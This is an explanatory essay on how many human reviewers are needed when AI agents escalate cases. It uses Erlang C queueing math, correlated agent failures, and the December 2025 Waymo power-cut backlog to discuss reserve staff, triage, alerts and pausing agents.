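Wang and colleagues suggest training the monitoring program to detect frustration earlier, but a more sensitive program would also raise more false alarms. At Alibaba, about 9 in every 100 of the agent's chats became emotional escalations. If a more sensitive program flagged 20 chats in every 100 and caught half of those 9 in time, workers would take over four or five chats that were heading for an emotional escalation and about 15 that were not.

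At least some of those 15 takeovers would still be useful, because some of the chats would have reached a person later for technical reasons. Customers also gave lower ratings when the agent finished alone than when a person handled the whole chat. The main drawback would be the extra staff time. At five minutes each, the 15 chats would take 75 minutes, or about 17 minutes for each emotional escalation the company caught early.

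## What happens when many cases fail at once

Even skilled people can repair an agent's failures only if they are free when the cases arrive. If a company hired just enough people to handle the average number of exceptions, its queue would keep growing, because cases pile up in busy minutes and staff can't recover the time they spend idle in quiet ones.

### Erlang's queueing model

The usual way to calculate how many people a desk needs comes from the study of telephone traffic. Agner Krarup Erlang, a Danish mathematician who worked for Copenhagen's telephone company, published his first paper on the subject in 1909. The inputs to the model now called Erlang C are the number of cases that arrive per hour (λ), the number one person can finish per hour (μ) and the number of people on duty (s).

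Dividing λ by μ gives the load, A, which is the average number of people the work keeps busy. The chance that a case has to wait, P, is

P = T / (1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aˢ⁻¹/(s − 1)! + T), where T = (Aˢ/s!) × s/(s − A).

The mean wait, including cases that do not wait, is P / (s × μ − λ), where the denominator is the desk's spare capacity.

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases an hour and escalates 5 percent of them. Each escalated case takes a person six minutes on average, and seven people are on duty. Then λ is 50, μ is 10 and A is 5. T is 54.3 and the other terms add up to 113.1, so P is 54.3/167.4, or about 32 percent. The seven people could handle another 20 cases an hour, so the mean wait is 0.324/20 of an hour, or about one minute.

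| Share of cases escalated | Escalations per hour | Share that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 32% | 1 minute |
| 6% | 60 | 61% | 3.7 minutes |
| 6.5% | 65 | 80% | 9.5 minutes |
| 7% | 70 | All, eventually | No stable length |

A rise from 5 to 6.5 percent would be easy to miss in a monthly report on the agent's accuracy, but it makes the wait almost ten times as long. At 7 percent, cases arrive as fast as seven people can finish them, so the queue never settles at a stable length.

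Each extra case also delays the others. Between 50 and 60 escalations an hour, each additional one adds about 17 minutes to the total time that customers spend waiting. Between 60 and 65, it adds about 80 minutes. In the cost rule, this delay is part of the cost of a review, so an agent should escalate less when the queue is long. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of offices where people check AI output, similarly finds that congestion makes reviewers more selective about what they check. That may be sensible for each case, but it reduces checking at the times when the agent may be failing most.

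### Why agents fail together

Erlang's model assumes that cases arrive independently. This is often reasonable for telephone calls, because one person's decision to call collect does not depend on a stranger's. If escalations arrived independently at an average of 50 an hour, there would be 70 or more in only about one of every 230 hours.

Copies of an AI agent are much less independent. They usually share a model, instructions and tools. If the payment system stops responding, every copy that tries to issue a refund fails. A faulty update can stop every copy within minutes.

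Suppose a fault makes the agent in the example escalate every case for ten minutes. About 167 cases arrive, the seven people finish about 12, and 155 are left. If they take cases in order, a customer who arrives at the end of the fault waits over two hours. Once the agent recovers, they have spare capacity for only 20 cases an hour, so they need almost eight hours to clear the backlog.

A company could reduce this risk, but not remove it, by running agents on models from different developers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites a test of over 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Agents running on different models also fail together when a payment system they all rely on fails. When many copies of an agent confidently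 make the same mistake, there may be no queue, because none of them escalates.

### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

The robotaxi company Waymo is the best-documented recent case. Its cars escalate in a similar way to AI agents, though they are not agents in the sense used here. When the driving software is unsure, it sends a question to remote staff, who give advice but do not steer the car. The software can accept or reject that advice.

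On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its driverless cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm it was safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars passed through more than 7,000 dark lights, but their requests for confirmation came in "a concentrated spike" and a backlog formed.

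According to Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026), some lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and replies slowed. Because a car waits until someone answers, some stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96 percent of these stops, some of which had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. According to the county transportation authority, SFCTA, company representatives later declined to tell city supervisors how long the cars had blocked traffic.

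The backlog also spread to the staff who answered Waymo's hotline for emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the city's dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent most of their call time on hold, including most of one 53-minute call. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Firefighters and police, whom Waymo was relying on as a last resort, had to move some cars themselves, and the power cut that stopped the cars had also raised the number of emergency calls by about 40 percent.

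Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February the company had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is plenty if few cars need help at once. But if 829 cars had each asked a one-minute question at the same time, and all 70 staff had been free, the last car would have waited about 12 minutes.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The two are hard to separate because managers decided how many people were on duty and when to suspend the service, while the software made the cars stand and wait for an answer.

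Before Waymo explained the backlog, the legal scholar Smith suggested several possible causes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their connection, or their software might have rejected the advice it received. A poor system for sorting and assigning requests could also have added to the delays caused by a shortage of staff. Waymo's account supports the explanation that the queue was overloaded, but it doesn't establish whether poor sorting contributed.

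### One answer for many cases

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out and notify the cars there, so that they ask for help less often. At a city hearing in March, its product director, Chinmay Jain, said cars notified this way would not need to contact remote staff about dark lights at all (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

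This works because the cases are related. Hundreds of cars needed an answer to nearly the same question, and one person could answer it for all of them. Similarly, a company whose payment system has failed could tell every copy of its agent to hold refunds and explain the delay to customers. But a wrong answer would also reach every copy, so the person who gives it needs more time and authority than someone handling one case.

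It also works only for an event that somebody has recognised. Dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after fireworks on 4 July 2026, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). A message about dark traffic lights would not have helped in either case. Neither report establishes that remote staff were overloaded.

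### Reserve staff and shared teams

The simplest remedy is to have more people on duty than the average load requires. At 65 escalations an hour, an eighth person would cut the mean wait from 9.5 minutes to about two. At the 80 cents a minute used earlier, the extra person costs $48 an hour, most of which pays for idle time when escalations are at their usual level. But reserve staff cannot cover a total failure. If the agent escalated all 1,000 cases an hour, even 100 people could not keep the queue stable.

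Staff on call are cheaper than staff on duty, but they take time to arrive and may be out of practice. At the end of the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said Waymo needed to be able to "flex to a much larger workforce in emergencies", according to The Voice of San Francisco.

Telephone engineers tried to make better use of the operators they already had. *Method and apparatus for sharing operators among assistance systems* (Bushnell, Hemmeter and Raghavan, 1986), an AT&T patent application, describes how an overloaded office could pass requests for an operator to another office that had signalled it had room. The second office's operator spoke to the customer and keyed in what she learned, while the first office's computer kept the record of the call and made the connections. She therefore had the information she needed about a call that had arrived at another office. The same arrangement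 let all but one of a group of offices close their operator desks at night.

The inventors noted that large teams serve requests more efficiently than small ones. Suppose two companies each have the seven-person desk from the example. With separate queues, their customers wait about a minute on average. If the 14 people share one queue, the mean wait falls to about 16 seconds. If one company's escalations then rise to 65 an hour while the other's stay at 50, the mean wait is still just under a minute. With its own queue, the busier desk would have had a mean wait of 9.5 minutes.

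Sharing staff means paying for training and for access to both companies' records. It helps only if the two desks are busy at different times. If both companies use the same agent and a faulty update reaches both at once, neither has anyone to lend. AT&T's design dealt with this by requiring the second office's permission, which protected that office's callers but left the first office's callers waiting.

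### What an agent should do while it waits

The harm a long queue does depends on what happens to each case while it waits. A refund request can usually wait an hour, but a car stopped in a traffic lane blocks everyone behind it. Smith has argued for years that the industry's standard should set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Pulling over before asking for help would be safer than stopping in the lane, though a car may not always have room to do so.

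*SARC* (2026), a framework for building limits into an agent's software, applies Erlang's formula to escalations and sets a deadline for each one. If nobody answers before the action becomes too hard to undo, the software refuses the action. In one example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager and is then refused. With the seven-person desk, about 1 percent of escalated cases would wait longer than ten minutes if the agent escalated 5 percent of all cases, and about 35 percent would if it escalated 6.5 percent. Refusing by default prevents unauthorised purchases, but during a surge it could stop many legitimate ones.

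Refusing to act is not always the safest choice. If a customer reports a stolen card and the agent does nothing, the thief can still use the card, so the agent should freeze it and let a person decide later whether to cancel it. A developer has to choose a default like this in advance for each kind of action.

While an agent waits, it should save its record of the case and tell the customer roughly when to expect a reply. It should stop retrying the tool that failed, because thousands of copies retrying at once could keep an overloaded payment system from recovering. Telephone operators could retry a busy circuit because they made only a few attempts at a time.

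Even a safe state may have a time limit. Some of the cars stranded in July ran out of power and had to be towed. An agent holding a hotel room for a customer may lose the room before a person replies.

### Which cases to answer first

When there are too few staff, a company can have them first take the cases where a delay would do the most harm. In the example with a backlog of 155 cases, suppose 16 are urgent. Staff can finish those in about 14 minutes if they start with them, but some would wait over two hours if staff took all the cases in order of arrival. Putting urgent cases first makes the other customers wait a little longer, and the total amount of work stays the same.

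Urgent cases have to be identified before a person has read them. The type of request may be enough to put a stolen card ahead of a late parcel, but a customer who describes an urgent problem badly could end up at the back of the queue. Less urgent cases also need a maximum wait, or a steady supply of urgent ones could delay them indefinitely.

The order can matter for other reasons too. Smith points out that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, so staff might have needed to free particular cars first. If 50 customers are waiting because a manager has not approved one change to the refund system, that approval should come before any of their cases. Waymo told the March hearing that it had created a triage system.

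### Slowing or stopping the agents

A company can also reduce escalations by giving the agent less work. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. If a reviewer's workload exceeds that maximum, the company should slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

Suppose the agent's escalation rate jumps to 30 percent. To keep escalations at 60 an hour, it can take only 200 cases an hour, so another 800 customers have to wait for the agent itself. If refunds are causing most of the escalations, the company can pause only refunds and let the agent continue with other requests.

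The company needs to notice the problem quickly. In the example, about eight escalations normally arrive every ten minutes. If they arrived independently, only about one ten-minute period in 2,400 would have 20 or more, so an alert set at 20 would give a false alarm about once every 17 days. If the agent began to escalate everything, the alert would sound after just over a minute. Waymo's service continued for almost an hour after requests began to surge.

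Stopping new work does not deal with cases already under way. Waymo's incident response manager said the company had not cancelled trips immediately because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. The city received the most reports of problems between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended the service.

A company can avoid some of this by stopping service before the trouble starts. According to *Monday Morning Headlines* (Barmann, 2026), Waymo paused all its San Francisco service on 23 November 2026 ahead of storms, with no end date. This kept its cars off streets that might flood, but it also left customers without rides on streets that stayed dry.

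Exercises can show whether such plans work. The city's transport agency wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of a robotaxi fleet, and it wants companies to test those plans with public agencies. Reid and colleagues recommend introducing faults into a system of agents before deployment. For a customer service agent, this could mean switching off the refund tool in a test environment and measuring how many cases reach the desk and how long the alert takes to sound.
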